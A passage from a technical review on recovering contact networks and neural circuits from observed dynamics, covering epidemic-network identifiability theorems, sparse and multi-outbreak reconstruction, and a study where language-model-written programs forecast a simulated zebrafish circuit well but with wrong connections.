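| 20% and 40% | 250 | 0.99 and 1.01 | 8 percentage points |
| 29% and 31% | 24,000 | 0.90 and 1.10 | 0.6 |
| 29.9% and 30.1% | 2.4 million | 0 and 2 | 0.06 |
| 30% and 30% | infinite | undetermined | 0 |

In the third row the graph is still structurally identifiable, but the estimate has the first community catching all its infections from the second and none from its own members. The estimate is wrong because the curves are so close together, but that closeness also makes the error harmless for prediction. If two communities always have nearly the same share of infected people, a third community's infections will be nearly the same whichever of the two it is in contact with.

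### Communities that behave alike

In a larger network, whole groups of communities can have identical curves. Keliger and Horváth call a network "block regular" if its communities can be sorted into blocks whose members all start with the same share infected, recover at the same rate and have the same total contact with each block. Members of a block then always face the same infection pressure, so their curves coincide, and one equation per block describes the whole epidemic. How a community's total contact with a block is divided among the block's members does not affect the curves.

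Prasse, Devriendt and Van Mieghem (2021), in *Clustering for epidemics on networks*, studied the same arrangement, which they call an equitable partition. In one example, nodes 1 and 2 form a block and node 3 is on its own. Each of nodes 1 and 2 has an infection rate of $a + \xi$ within itself and $a - \xi$ from the other. These rates add up to $2a$ whatever $\xi$ is. Both nodes have the same rate of contact with node 3.

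If nodes 1 and 2 start in the same state, $\xi$ has no effect on the epidemic. With $\xi = a$ they never infect each other, and with $\xi = -a$ they infect each other but there is no transmission within either node. No amount of data from such outbreaks can distinguish the two cases.

Keliger and Horváth conjecture that reconstruction fails only when communities behave alike in this way. A result by Prasse and colleagues seems to refute this. They solved the SIS equations exactly for a population in which everyone mixes equally and recovers at the same rate. In their solution, the list of states stays in a two-dimensional plane whatever the starting values, so with three or more communities the Gram matrix cannot be invertible, even if no two curves agree.

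For example, let three communities of equal size start with 20%, 30% and 40% infected, and let all the weights be 1. The middle curve is then always the average of the other two, so $z_1 + z_3 = 2z_2$, and the weights

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.875 & 1.25 & 0.875 \\ 1.25 & 0.5 & 1.25 \\ 0.875 & 1.25 & 0.875 \end{pmatrix}$$

put exactly the same pressure on every community as the true weights do. Here the cause is that the true matrix is zero in some directions, since equal mixing makes the pressure depend only on the average infection level. Prasse and colleagues had allowed for this. They proved, under mild conditions, that when the states stay within a fixed smaller space, that space comes from blocks, possibly together with directions in which the matrix is zero. The failed conjecture does no damage to the theorems below.

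### Almost every graph is recoverable in principle

Exact coincidences like these are rare if the weights are arbitrary real numbers. Keliger and Horváth proved that for the SI model (the SIS model without recovery from infection), almost every graph is recoverable, whatever the starting values. Here, "almost every" means that weights drawn at random from a continuous range would give an unrecoverable graph with probability zero.

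The proof relies on the late stage of the epidemic. The degree of community $i$, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\pi_j$, is its total contact with the population. Eventually nearly everyone is infected, so the pressure on community $i$ approaches $d_i$, and the share of its members who are still healthy shrinks roughly like $e^{-d_i t}$. In almost every graph all the degrees are different, so each community approaches full infection at a different rate.

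Suppose some linear combination of the curves is always zero. Since all the curves approach 1, its coefficients must add up to zero, so the same combination of the healthy shares is also always zero. After a long time, the community with the smallest degree has a far larger healthy share than any other. The other terms are too small to cancel its term, so its coefficient must be zero. Repeating the argument with the next smallest degree, and so on, shows that every coefficient is zero, so the Gram matrix is invertible.

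The proof thus distinguishes the communities by the tiny shares of residents who are still healthy. With a degree of 1, the healthy share falls to about one in a million after 14 units of time, so a city district has no healthy residents left to count. A graph can also be recoverable but extremely close to an unrecoverable one. As a sequence of recoverable graphs approaches an unrecoverable one, the recovery formula becomes increasingly ill-conditioned, as in the table above. This closeness is unavoidable in large networks, and proving this requires a way to measure the distance between two graphs.

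### The cut norm and the regularity lemma

One could measure the distance by comparing the weights pair by pair. Keliger and Horváth use a more lenient measure, the cut norm, which compares total contact between groups:

$$\|W - \hat{W}\|_\square = \max_{S,\,S'} \Big|\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S'} (w_{ij} - \hat{w}_{ij})\,\pi_i\pi_j\Big|.$$

Any two groups of communities $S$ and $S'$, which may overlap, have a total amount of contact between them in each graph. The distance is the largest difference between the two graphs' totals over all choices of groups.

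Many differences between individual links cancel in these sums. Suppose we draw two graphs on the same million nodes by tossing a coin for every pair in each graph. About half of all pairs will be linked in one graph but not the other. But each graph will link about half of the pairs between any two large groups, so the cut-norm distance between the graphs is close to zero. Keliger and Horváth show that if two networks are close in cut norm and have similar starting values and recovery rates, their epidemic curves are close too. Trying to recover individual links from the curves would therefore be hopeless in a network of this kind. The remaining question is whether the curves can be used to recover how strongly large groups mix.

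The weak form of Szemerédi's regularity lemma used here guarantees that the nodes of any large graph can be sorted into blocks so that replacing each edge weight with the average weight between the two blocks it connects changes the graph very little in cut norm. The number of blocks needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the graph. For an epidemic, the blocks must also group communities with similar starting values and recovery rates, which takes only a limited number of further divisions.

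This supplies the theory that the simulations lacked. If 50 blocks describe a network well, its curves are close to those of a network with at most 50 different curves, so they lie close to a space of at most 50 dimensions, whether the network has a thousand communities or a million.

### A wrong graph with nearly the right curves

Keliger and Horváth's theorem on reconstruction concerns communities of equal size. For every error $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a size $n_0$ such that every network with at least $n_0$ communities has a false counterpart $\hat{W}$ satisfying

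$$\|W - \hat{W}\|_\square \ge \frac{m}{16} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i(t) - \hat{z}_i(t)| < \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The distance $m/16$ stays the same however small $\varepsilon$ is, so even a modeller who demands an extremely good fit cannot exclude a graph that is wrong about how large groups mix.

They construct the false graph in three steps. First, they replace the true network with its block version, which changes the curves by less than $\varepsilon/2$. Next, they divide each block into an odd half and an even half, double the weights between two odd or two even communities, and set the weights between odd and even communities to zero. Every community keeps its total contact with every block, so this step does not change the curves. Finally, they restore the original starting values and recovery rates, which changes the curves by less than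 another $\varepsilon/2$. The second step moves the graph by at least $m/8$ in cut norm, and the block version was within $m/16$ of the true graph, so the false graph is at least $m/16$ away from the true one.

If every block has an even number of communities, the false graph splits the population into two halves that never meet, whereas in the true graph everyone has some contact with everyone else. A health authority relying on the false graph would conclude that banning travel between the halves would achieve nothing, when the ban would actually remove about half of the infection pressure.

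The theorem requires the communities to be equal in size, or at least to have some regularity in their sizes. If one community contains nearly the whole population, only the weight within that community matters, so there is little else to get wrong. The theorem also proves only that a wrong graph that predicts the curves well exists, not that a given fitting method, such as the LASSO, would select it.

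### Why a good fit to the past is enough for prediction

The theorem on prediction applies to whatever graph the method does select. Keliger and Horváth measure its misfit by the error in infection pressure along the true epidemic,

$$H_T = \left(\int_0^T \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w_{ij} - \hat{w}_{ij})\,\pi_j z_j(t)\Big)^2 dt\right)^{1/2}.$$

They prove that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ such that $H_{T_0} < \delta$ implies $H_T < \varepsilon$. A small error in the pressures implies a small error in the curves, so a graph that fits the past closely enough also forecasts well. The same $\delta$ works for networks of any size, as long as the true and fitted weights lie between 0 and $M$.

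For a single network of fixed size this is fairly easy to see. Because the curves are smooth, an error that affects the pressure after $T_0$ must also have affected it before $T_0$, so $H_T$ is at most some constant times $H_{T_0}$. But the constant might grow without limit as the networks get larger.

The proof rules out the worst consequence of this by contradiction. If the theorem were false, there would be a sequence of networks, each with an error in its weights that barely affects the pressure before $T_0$ and clearly affects it afterwards. The regularity lemma implies that any sequence of networks, after suitable relabelling of the nodes, contains a subsequence that converges to a graphon, a continuous version of a graph with infinitely many nodes. This graphon would have an error with no effect before $T_0$ and a clear effect afterwards, which the smoothness of the curves makes impossible.

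Such an argument shows that $\delta$ exists without giving its value, so the proved result gives no rate at which the later error shrinks as the fit improves. Keliger and Horváth conjecture a stronger statement, that $H_T$ is at most a fixed multiple of $H_{T_0}$, with the same constant for all networks of a given size and even for all sizes. If this is true, halving the error in the fit would halve the guaranteed bound on the later error.

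The proof also covers imperfect data. The misfit that a modeller calculates from noisy measurements at separate times is close to the true misfit if the measurements are close together and the errors in the starting values, recovery rates and estimated rates of change are small. But taking measurements closer together can increase the errors in the estimated rates of change. If each infected share is off by up to 0.001 and the measurements are 0.1 time units apart, the estimated rate of change can be off by 0.02, and measuring twice as often doubles that possible error.

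### Degrees can be recovered

The curves do reveal something about the graph. In the SI model the healthy share shrinks like $e^{-d_i t}$, so the degree can be read from the long-run curve:

$$d_i = \lim_{t \to \infty} -\frac{1}{t}\log\big(1 - z_i(t)\big).$$

Keliger and Horváth relate this to the earlier simulations, where the surrogate's degree distribution was one sign that it was wrong. In the SI model, if a surrogate's curves converge to the true ones, its degrees must too. The two results are compatible because Prasse and Van Mieghem simulated an epidemic with recovery, which the SI model lacks, and counted links, whereas $d_i$ is a sum of weights. Five links of weight 1 give the same $d_i$ as one link of weight 5.

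Angulo and colleagues found that inferring even the number of links at each node generally requires data as informative as inferring the whole matrix does. A link of strength one-millionth counts as a link and a link of strength zero does not, but the two have practically the same effect on the data. The sum of a node's link weights is easier to infer because it equals the infection pressure on that node when everyone is infected, and an SI epidemic eventually comes close to that state. If infected nodes can recover, the epidemic settles at a lower level, and the long-run curves show the pressure at that level instead.

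Estimates of degree can be useful even without a reconstruction of the network. *Finding Super-spreaders in SIS Epidemics* (2026) describes a method for finding only the nodes with the most contacts, whose removal can greatly change an epidemic.

### How far the proof reaches

The theorem on reconstruction involves sizes far beyond any real population. In the version of the regularity lemma that Keliger and Horváth use, a graph with weights of at most 1 may need up to $2^{200}$ blocks for an accuracy of 0.1 in cut norm, and their proof requires at least four times as many communities as blocks. That is the worst case, and a population that mixes by age and neighbourhood would need far fewer. Still, the proof explains only why the effect must appear at large enough sizes. It does not predict the effect at the 410 nodes of the exhibition, where simulation is the only evidence.

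The forecast can extend to any fixed date $T$, but the theorem's guarantee weakens as $T$ grows. The bound that converts errors in pressure into errors in the curves contains the factor $e^{3MT}$, which is about ten trillion when $M = 1$ and $T = 10$. Actual errors are usually much smaller than the bound, since most epidemics in the model settle down.

Both theorems assume that the form of the equation is known, and they need accurate recovery rates. Without this knowledge, even simple summaries of an epidemic can be impossible to determine from the data. *Structure-Preserving Universal Differential Equations for Epidemic Dynamics* (2026) studies models that learn the transmission rates as an unknown function of the epidemic's state. It proves that two such models can agree on all the observed curves and still have different basic reproduction numbers if the observations stay away from the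 disease-free state.

Prior knowledge about the graph can make it easier to reconstruct. Angulo and colleagues show that if the weights can take only a few known values, such as 0 and 1, exact data can generally determine the graph without an invertible Gram matrix. A modeller who knew that all weights were 0 or 1 could reject the false graph above if its doubled weights were 2. Keliger and Horváth allow any weights in a continuous range, so their modeller cannot use this test.

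As with the simulated surrogates, a good forecast is guaranteed only for the outbreak that supplied the data. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) describes the same limit for linear systems whose trajectory stays inside a smaller space. The false graph with two separate halves matches the epidemic because infection begins at similar levels in both halves. If a second outbreak began only in the odd-numbered communities, the false graph would predict that the even-numbered ones stay healthy forever, but they would soon be infected.

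Finally, the construction of the false graph requires every pair of communities to be in contact, but at the exhibition only about 3% of the possible links existed. The theorem on prediction allows weights of zero, but both theorems cap the weights, so one community's influence on another is at most $M/n$, which shrinks to zero as the network grows. This cap is reasonable for districts of a city that all exchange travellers, but not for a network of individuals who each meet ten others out of a million, where one infected contact can account for all of a person's risk.

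## Sparse graphs and repeated outbreaks: when the contact network can be recovered

Keliger and Horváth constructed their false graphs for populations in which every community has contact with every other. But most contact networks between individuals have few links, and knowing this can help a modeller recover the network. In *Network Reconstruction and Prediction of Epidemic Outbreaks for NIMFA Processes*, Prasse and Van Mieghem (2018) recovered sparse networks from a single simulated outbreak and denser ones from several.

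### One outbreak on a sparse network

The model is an SIS epidemic that advances in discrete steps. If $v_i[k]$ is the infected share of group $i$ at step $k$, then

$$v_i[k+1] = (1-\delta)\,v_i[k] + \beta\,(1-v_i[k])\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,v_j[k].$$

Each $a_{ij}$ is 1 or 0, links work in both directions, and all links share one infection rate $\beta$. The modeller sees every $v_i[k]$ exactly but knows neither the links nor the two rates. Rearranging the equation gives

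$$\frac{v_i[k+1]-v_i[k]}{1-v_i[k]} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} (\beta a_{ij})\,v_j[k] - \delta\,\frac{v_i[k]}{1-v_i[k]},$$

which is linear in the unknowns $\beta a_{ij}$ and $\delta$. With 100 groups there are 4,950 possible links, so there are 4,951 unknowns.

Prasse and Van Mieghem knew in 2018 that these equations are severely ill-conditioned. The numerical rank of the observed states hardly rose as the network grew beyond 20 groups. With 100 groups, the rank would have to be about 50 for the equations alone to have a single solution.

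They therefore used basis pursuit, which picks the non-negative solution with the smallest sum among those that satisfy the equations exactly. The idea comes from a theorem in compressed sensing. If only $s$ of $p$ unknown numbers are non-zero, and the measurements are suitably random, on the order of $s\log(p/s)$ measurements are enough to recover all of them exactly. Measurements from an epidemic are not random in this way, and checking whether a given set of measurements meets the theorem's condition is computationally intractable in general. The theorem was a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works for epidemics comes from simulation.

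A numerical solver returns small non-zero values even for absent links, so the method also needs a cut-off. The researchers chose one that split the estimates into two tight clusters, tried 200 others close to it, re-estimated $\beta$ and $\delta$ for each resulting network, and kept the network with the smallest error. This step relies on all links being equally strong.

They tested the method on random graphs, with an infection rate 10% above the level at which an epidemic can persist. Each group started at no more than 1% of its eventual infection level, and they observed the epidemic until it had practically settled. Whether the method could reconstruct the network depended much more on the number of links per group than on the number of groups. The method estimated the recovery rate accurately even when it did not reconstruct the network accurately. For networks with an average of 40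 links per group, the reconstruction improved quickly as they added outbreaks.

They also concluded that the early part of one outbreak is enough to reconstruct a sparse network, but the evidence for this is weaker. For 200 networks of 100 groups, they found the point after which all forecasts stayed within 5% of the true values, which came well before the epidemic settled. This tests only prediction, and their later work shows that a wrong graph can pass the same test.

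### Why the later reconstruction failed

The 2018 networks and the exhibition network from the 2022 paper differ in several ways at once.

| | Sparse networks, 2018 | Exhibition network, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 100 in the forecasting test | 410 |
| Average links per node | 8, or about 2 | About 13 |
| Link strengths | All equal | Random, between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fitting | All nodes together, with two-way links | Each node separately |
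| Recovery rates | Unknown | Known |
| Observed period | From the start until the epidemic settles | First fifth of the simulation |
| Rates of change | Exact | Approximate |

Sparsity and size can't be the whole explanation. The yeast network had only 1.4 links per gene, and the brain network had 78 nodes with about nine links each, yet their surrogates scored just 0.57 and 0.54. This comparison is imperfect because those two processes follow other equations. It also matters little that the later graphs were real, since Prasse and Van Mieghem report good forecasts with wrong links on random graphs too. Noise doesn't explain the difference either, because the data in both comparisons were noise-free.

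The remaining conditions are what the modeller knew in advance and how complete the data were. Two-way links make the network easier to recover. In the three-node example, moving a link from node 3 to node 2 left node 1's curve unchanged. If the link works in both directions, the same move also shifts infection pressure from node 3 to node 2, which changes their curves. Neither paper varies these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

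The 2020 test on 1,000 nodes, where the numerical rank never exceeded 32, shows that the equations have no unique solution without prior knowledge. This was also true in 2018, so the test is consistent with the earlier success. Prasse and Van Mieghem go further than the test supports when they write that inferring the network is "impossible in practice", since a modeller who can assume that the links are few, equal and two-way may still succeed.

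This success probably depends on very precise data. In the 2018 simulations, the singular values, which measure how strongly the observed states vary in each direction, fell exponentially. Rounding the case counts would hide most of these directions, and the form of basis pursuit used there requires the equations to hold exactly. Some variants tolerate errors, but the 2018 experiments did not include noisy data.

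### More outbreaks, more directions

A second outbreak on the same network adds equations with the same unknown links. In the three-node example, nodes 2 and 3 always had equal infection levels, so the data on node 1 fixed only the sum $a_{12} + a_{13} = 2$. Suppose a second outbreak starts with node 2 at 0.1 and node 3 at 0.5. The infection pressure on node 1 is then 1, which gives

$$0.1\,a_{12} + 0.5\,a_{13} = 1.$$

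Together the two equations have a single solution, $a_{12} = 0$ and $a_{13} = 2$, which is the true one.

The number of outbreaks needed depends on how many new modes each one excites. If each outbreak explores 15 modes, recovering a network of 410 people without prior knowledge requires at least 28 outbreaks. The real number would be higher, because different outbreaks excite some of the same modes. In the SIS model, outbreaks all end in the same steady state if the disease persists, so most of the new information comes from their early stages.

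In the supplement to their 2022 paper, Prasse and Van Mieghem fitted surrogates to several trajectories on one network. As the number of trajectories grew, forecasts from new starting states became more accurate and the fitted matrix came closer to the true graph. This follows from the condition on modes. A surrogate $\hat{A}$ that forecasts one outbreak has to agree with $A$ only on that outbreak's modes. If it forecasts outbreaks that together span all $N$ directions, then $\hat{A}x = Ax$ for $N$ independent states $x$, so $\hat{A} = A$. Accurate forecasts from sufficiently varied starting states are therefore evidence of recovery, to the extent that the measurements can resolve all those directions.

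Epidemiologists can't restart an outbreak from a place they choose, but different diseases may spread along the same routes. Li, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used this idea to infer how people travel between places in *Learning graph topology from metapopulation epidemic encoder-decoder*. They simulated several pathogens spreading on one travel network and gave each pathogen its own starting place, transmission rate and recovery rate. In their model, people become immune after recovering, and the data are daily new cases in each place.

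One part of Li and colleagues' neural network compares the case curves of every pair of places, averages their similarity over all pathogens, and uses that average to estimate the link between the two places. The other part simulates the epidemics on the estimated network. Training adjusts the links and the disease parameters together until the simulated cases match the observed ones. They found that the inferred network became much more accurate as they added pathogens.

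Their simulations show the likely reason. On graphs with a few very well-connected places, the places near the origin of an outbreak fall into three or four groups by distance from it, and the curves within a group look alike. With one disease, two places can have similar curves just because they are equally far from the origin, but a disease that starts elsewhere can give them different curves.

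The method has been shown to work only when the diseases are independent, so that catching one gives no immunity to another, and all spread over the same network. Li and colleagues themselves point out that airline routes are a suitable network for influenza but not for HIV.

### What incomplete data can reveal

A modeller may need only some of the information in the matrix, such as which links exist, whether each influence is positive or negative, or how many links each node has. Angulo and colleagues call any such quantity a property of the matrix. A modeller can recover a property from data if any two matrices that differ in it would produce different curves. The two obstacles they identify are uncertainty about the interaction functions and data with too little excitation.

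If the interaction functions are uncertain but the excitation is sufficient, a modeller cannot recover the weights or their signs, because a change in a weight can offset a change in the scale or sign of its function. The modeller may still be able to recover which nodes directly influence which others, provided that nodes interact in pairs.

Insufficient excitation is less forgiving. What held for the number of links at each node holds for all these properties: even with fully known functions, they generally require data as informative as the whole matrix does. "Generally" here excludes coincidences that the slightest change would destroy. Suppose the data on a node with two possible incoming links yield only the equation

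$$a_1 + 0 \cdot a_2 = 0.$$

This leaves $a_2$ undetermined but shows that the first link is absent. If the assumed interaction functions are slightly wrong, however, and the correct equation is $a_1 + 0.001\,a_2 = 0$, then $a_1 = -0.001\,a_2$, and the first link may exist with a tiny weight.

Prior knowledge can exclude this possibility. Suppose the modeller knows that every weight is either negligible (at most 0.01 in size) or between 0.5 and 1.5. Since $a_2$ is at most 1.5, $a_1$ is at most 0.0015 in size, so the first link is effectively absent. Because no weight has a size between 0.01 and 0.5, small errors in the equations would not change this conclusion, although the value of $a_2$ is still unknown.

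Angulo and colleagues apply this to two species in a food web whose populations have stopped changing. Constant populations give only one equation for the two weights that affect each species, so the weights can't be determined. If the modeller knows the species' growth rates and suitable bounds on the weights, they can still work out who eats whom from the same data. Alternatively, they can collect better data, for instance by starting the two populations at different levels and recording how they change.

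Even when prior knowledge makes the answer unique, the answer may still be hard to find. In the 2018 reconstruction problem, requiring every weight to be either zero or exactly $\beta$ might have singled out the true network despite the low rank. Prasse and Van Mieghem dropped this requirement because searching all the networks that satisfy it seemed computationally infeasible, and used the preference for a small sum instead.

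### Fast travel hides the routes

The excitation condition is a matter of yes or no, and a network can satisfy it by a margin too small to be useful. Beaufort, Massé and colleagues (2021), in *Network Reconstruction Problem for an Epidemic Reaction-Diffusion*, studied this in a model where people catch a disease at home and also move between places. For the infected population $I_n$ of place $n$,

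$$\frac{dI_n}{dt} = \beta_n S_n I_n - \delta_n I_n + \sum_{j} M_{nj} I_j,$$

where $S_n$ is the susceptible population and the matrix $M$ contains the rates of movement. The task is to find $M$ when the infection and recovery rates are known.

They proved that for almost every $M$ and almost every starting state, the population vectors observed at $N$ different times are linearly independent, so exact data would determine the travel network. But they also proved that if the population starts in its long-run distribution across the places, the numerical rank of the observations falls to 1 as travel becomes faster.

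Fast travel mixes people before local differences in infection can develop. Each place then has a fixed share of all infected people, and the national epidemic follows the same curve as one in a single well-mixed population. A city with twice the population of another always has twice as many infected people, whichever roads connect them.

In simulations with 30 places, the AUC of the reconstructed links fell as travel became faster and rose again with more frequent observations. This is probably because the method estimates rates of change from the difference between successive states, and that estimate is poor when people move a lot between observations.

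Beaufort and colleagues also compared types of network at sizes from 20 to 140 places. The AUC was above 0.8 for small networks, far better than the surrogates' scores, and it declined as the networks grew, while the forecasts improved. Randomly connected graphs, on which people mix most, had the lowest AUC and the smallest forecast errors. Graphs with a few highly connected places generally had the highest AUC, but their forecast errors were about five times larger. As with the two communities whose curves nearly coincided, mixing makes the links harder to recover and makes errors in the inferred links less harmful to the forecasts.

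### Randomness and longer records

In the smooth epidemics of the previous section, longer observation could not make an unrecoverable graph recoverable. But real infections are partly random, and this randomness keeps pushing the system into new states. *Duality between predictability and reconstructability in complex systems* (Murphy, Thibeault and colleagues, 2023) analyses what can be inferred about the graph from a record of such a process.

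They measure uncertainty by entropy, the minimum average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine something. Let $H(G)$ be the entropy of the graph before any observation, and $H(X)$ the entropy of the recorded process when the graph is unknown. The mutual information $I(X;G)$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is the same in both directions, but dividing it by the two entropies gives two different coefficients:

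$$U(G \mid X) = \frac{I(X;G)}{H(G)}, \qquad U(X \mid G) = \frac{I(X;G)}{H(X)}.$$

They call the first reconstructability and the second predictability. They proved that, for a broad class of random processes, once the record is long enough, extending it raises reconstructability and lowers predictability, which is the duality in the paper's title.

For example, there are 252 graphs with five labelled nodes and five links, so $H(G)$ is about 8 bits if all are equally likely. If a short record contains 100 bits and shares 2 of them with the graph, reconstructability is 2/8 = 0.25 and predictability is 2/100 = 0.02. If a record ten times as long contains 1,000 bits and shares 6, the coefficients are 0.75 and 0.006. The shared information can never exceed 8 bits, but each further step adds new random events to the record.

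The theorem does not give the required length of a record. Prasse and Van Mieghem cite their earlier work, which suggests that for random SIS epidemics between individuals, the number of observations needed for exact reconstruction grows almost exponentially with the size of the network. That was one reason they turned to groups, whose infected shares follow smooth equations.

Murphy and colleagues use "predictability" to mean the share of the process's information that the graph determines, which they acknowledge is not the standard meaning. This differs from forecast accuracy. If the nodes do not affect one another, predictability is zero, even if each node's future follows perfectly from its own past. In a deterministic epidemic with a known start and known rates, the graph determines the entire course, so predictability is 1 whatever the length of the record, but a wrong surrogate may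 still forecast that epidemic well. The fall in predictability with longer records therefore does not mean that forecasts get worse as data accumulate.

A variant of their measure comes closer to forecasting because it quantifies how much the graph adds to knowledge of the future when the past is already known. In tests on five-node graphs with three random processes, the duality persisted when the known past was a single step or half of the record. When only the last five steps counted as the future, it disappeared for two of the three processes, including the SIS epidemic.

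## A simulated zebrafish brain: accurate forecasts with wrong connections

In most of the epidemic studies, the modeller knew the form of the equations and had to find only the graph. Neuroscientists who record a brain's activity usually know neither, and nobody knows the brain's true connections in enough detail to check a fitted model's connections against them. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) avoided this problem by recording from a simulated fish. An automated search found models that forecast the fish's neural activity almost perfectly, and the researchers then compared the models' connections with the true circuit.

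### The circuit and the recordings

Zebrafish larvae follow large moving patterns, a reflex that stabilises their position. The open-source simulator simZFish reproduces this reflex with a virtual body, two cameras for eyes and a neural circuit based on findings from real fish. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 36 units of this circuit. Eight early pretectal units (ePT) receive motion signals from the eyes. Twenty-four late pretectal units (lPT) combine the ePT signals to detect patterns such as outward motion on both sides. Four command units control swimming speed and turning.

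The ePT units have a memory. If $u_t$ is the list of eight sensory signals at step $t$, the ePT activities are

$$e_t = (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1} + \alpha\,u_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 while the fish swims. The lPT units have no memory. The activity of a typical one depends only on the ePT activities at the same moment:

$$l_t = \sigma\big(\omega\,(w \cdot e_t - b)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the list of the unit's incoming weights, $b$ its threshold and $\omega$ its gain, and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In four of the 24 lPT units, the threshold drops when two particular ePT units are active together.

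The fish saw stripes moving in four conditions: outward in both eyes, inward in both eyes, and two mixed conditions with inward motion in one eye and outward in the other. Lueckmann and colleagues used the first 70% of the data from three conditions to fit models, the next 10% to choose between them and the last 20% for testing. They kept the fourth condition for a test on a different distribution.

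In both tests, a model received the starting state of the 36 units and then, at every step, the sensory signals and whether the fish was swimming. It had to predict the activity of all 36 units for 256 steps. The score is the average absolute error, with activity on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Models written by a language model

Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote each candidate model as a short program that computes the next state from the current state and the inputs. The search trained each program and measured its error on the data reserved for choosing between models. It then picked one of the programs, favouring those with low errors and those it had rarely picked, and prompted Gemini to modify it. Each search could try up to 500 programs, starting from one that returned the current state unchanged.

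Lueckmann and colleagues ran two searches. In the first, they gave the language model no information about the circuit. They did tell it that the final test would contain unfamiliar visual patterns, and that the program had to capture causal rules instead of memorising. But the search scored programs only on the familiar conditions, so it could not favour causal rules over memorisation.

For the second search, the researchers added a description of the wiring, including which groups of units depend on which and a table of the links between ePT and lPT units. They left out the strengths of the links, whether they excite or inhibit, and the functions that turn inputs into activity.

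### Comparing connections by their effects

A program's internal parts need not correspond to the fish's units. The best program from the first search, for instance, makes its predictions in a hidden space of 256 dimensions. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore compared effective connectivity, which measures how much a small change in one unit's activity changes another unit's activity at the next step. The table of these effects is the Jacobian,

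$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_i(t+1)}{\partial a_j(t)},$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the activity of unit $i$. They set all inputs to zero and averaged $J$ over 11 states. In each of these, all 36 units have the same activity, from 0 in the first state to 1 in the last. The connectivity error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the model's $J$ and the true one.

Their second measure was the impulse response. They started the model with either one unit fully active and the others silent, or all units fully active, and let it run for 256 steps without sensory input. The error is the average difference between the model's response and the true circuit's response after the same start. Both measures involve states that the fish's circuit may never reach during normal behaviour, so they are closer to interventions than to forecasts.

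### Nearly perfect forecasts

The table shows the program with the best score in each search and the median of each search's 50 best.

| | Best, no wiring | Best, with wiring | Median, no wiring | Median, with wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, familiar conditions | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Forecast error, new condition | 0.140 | 0.00027 | 0.0083 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity error | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
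| Impulse response error, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulse response error, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

On the familiar conditions, the best program without wiring information had an error almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. On the new condition, its error was 2,800 times higher, which was 14% of the full range of activity and 17 times the median for the 50 best programs from the same search. Choosing the program by its accuracy on familiar conditions therefore did not prevent poor generalisation.

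The winner's connections were wrong too. It missed most of the influence of the ePT units on the lPT units and instead had the lPT units influencing one another, which they don't do in the true circuit. The best program with wiring information recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition between the two groups and its relative strengths. Its forecast error also rose on the new condition, by a factor of 27, but remained tiny.

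### A wrong circuit that no new stimulus can expose

The equations above show why false links among the lPT units can be compatible with good forecasts. Let $s_t = \omega(w \cdot e_t - b)$ be the total input to an lPT unit before squashing. Substituting the rule for $e_t$ gives

$$s_t = (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1} + \alpha\,\omega\,(w \cdot u_t - b).$$

We can calculate the earlier total $s_{t-1}$ from the unit's own earlier activity, since $l_{t-1} = \sigma(s_{t-1})$ and $\sigma$ can be inverted. So two different circuits make identical forecasts. In the true circuit, the lPT unit has no memory and receives its input from the ePT units. In the false one, the unit has no link from the ePT units, and its activity depends on its own past activity and on direct input from the senses.

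The equivalence is exact for every stimulus in the 20 lPT units that follow the simple rule, so testing the false circuit on more visual conditions would never reveal the error. Setting an lPT unit's activity from outside would reveal it, provided the ePT units stayed silent. The unit would return to its resting level in one step in the true circuit, but its activity would take about a hundred steps to fade in the false one.

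The programs from the first search did not find this exact solution, or they would have done better on the new condition. But a cruder version was easy to find. Activity changes very little in one step, so copying each lPT unit's last value predicts the next step well, and the search started from a program that did this. Copying the 24 lPT values adds 24 false entries of size 1 to the Jacobian, enough to produce a connectivity error of $\sqrt{24} \approx 4.9$.

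### How much a new condition can show

Lueckmann and colleagues propose that a low error on the new condition is "a strong proxy" for having learned the correct mechanisms, and they recommend that researchers working with real recordings make such tests their main measure. Across the two searches, the programs with wiring information were far better at both predicting the new condition and recovering the connections, which is consistent with this proposal. But the wiring information could have produced each improvement separately.

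Comparing programs from the same search avoids this problem, and the evidence there is much weaker. For the middle half of the 50 best programs without wiring information, the error on the new condition ranged from 0.0064 to 0.0235, almost a factor of four. Their connectivity errors all lay close together, with the middle half between 7.55 and 7.73. So one program could generalise several times better than another even though their connections were about equally wrong. The impulse response errors varied more, from 0.10 to 0.21 at rest, and may follow the forecast error more closely, but the paper gives no correlation between the two.

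The new condition also differed little from the other three. Each eye sees either inward or outward motion, which makes four combinations, and any three of them show both kinds of motion to each eye. The fourth condition therefore tests only whether a model correctly combines familiar signals from the two eyes. Vertical motion or motion in only one eye would be a harder test. Because this test is mild, failing it is strong evidence against a model's mechanism, but passing it is much weaker evidence in favour.

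It is also hard to say how low the error must be for a model to pass. The median program without wiring information had an error of 0.0083, less than 1% of the full range, which would please most modellers working with real data. It looks poor only next to the 0.0003 that the other search achieved on noise-free recordings. Measurement noise in a real brain could easily hide this difference.

### How much the wiring description supplied

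The Jacobian has $36 \times 36 = 1{,}296$ entries. The description of which groups depend on which implies that 992 of them are zero, including all 576 between lPT units. False links among lPT units were the most visible error of the first search. The description ruled out these links, and with them the false circuit derived above, before the second search began, so that search did not discover their absence.

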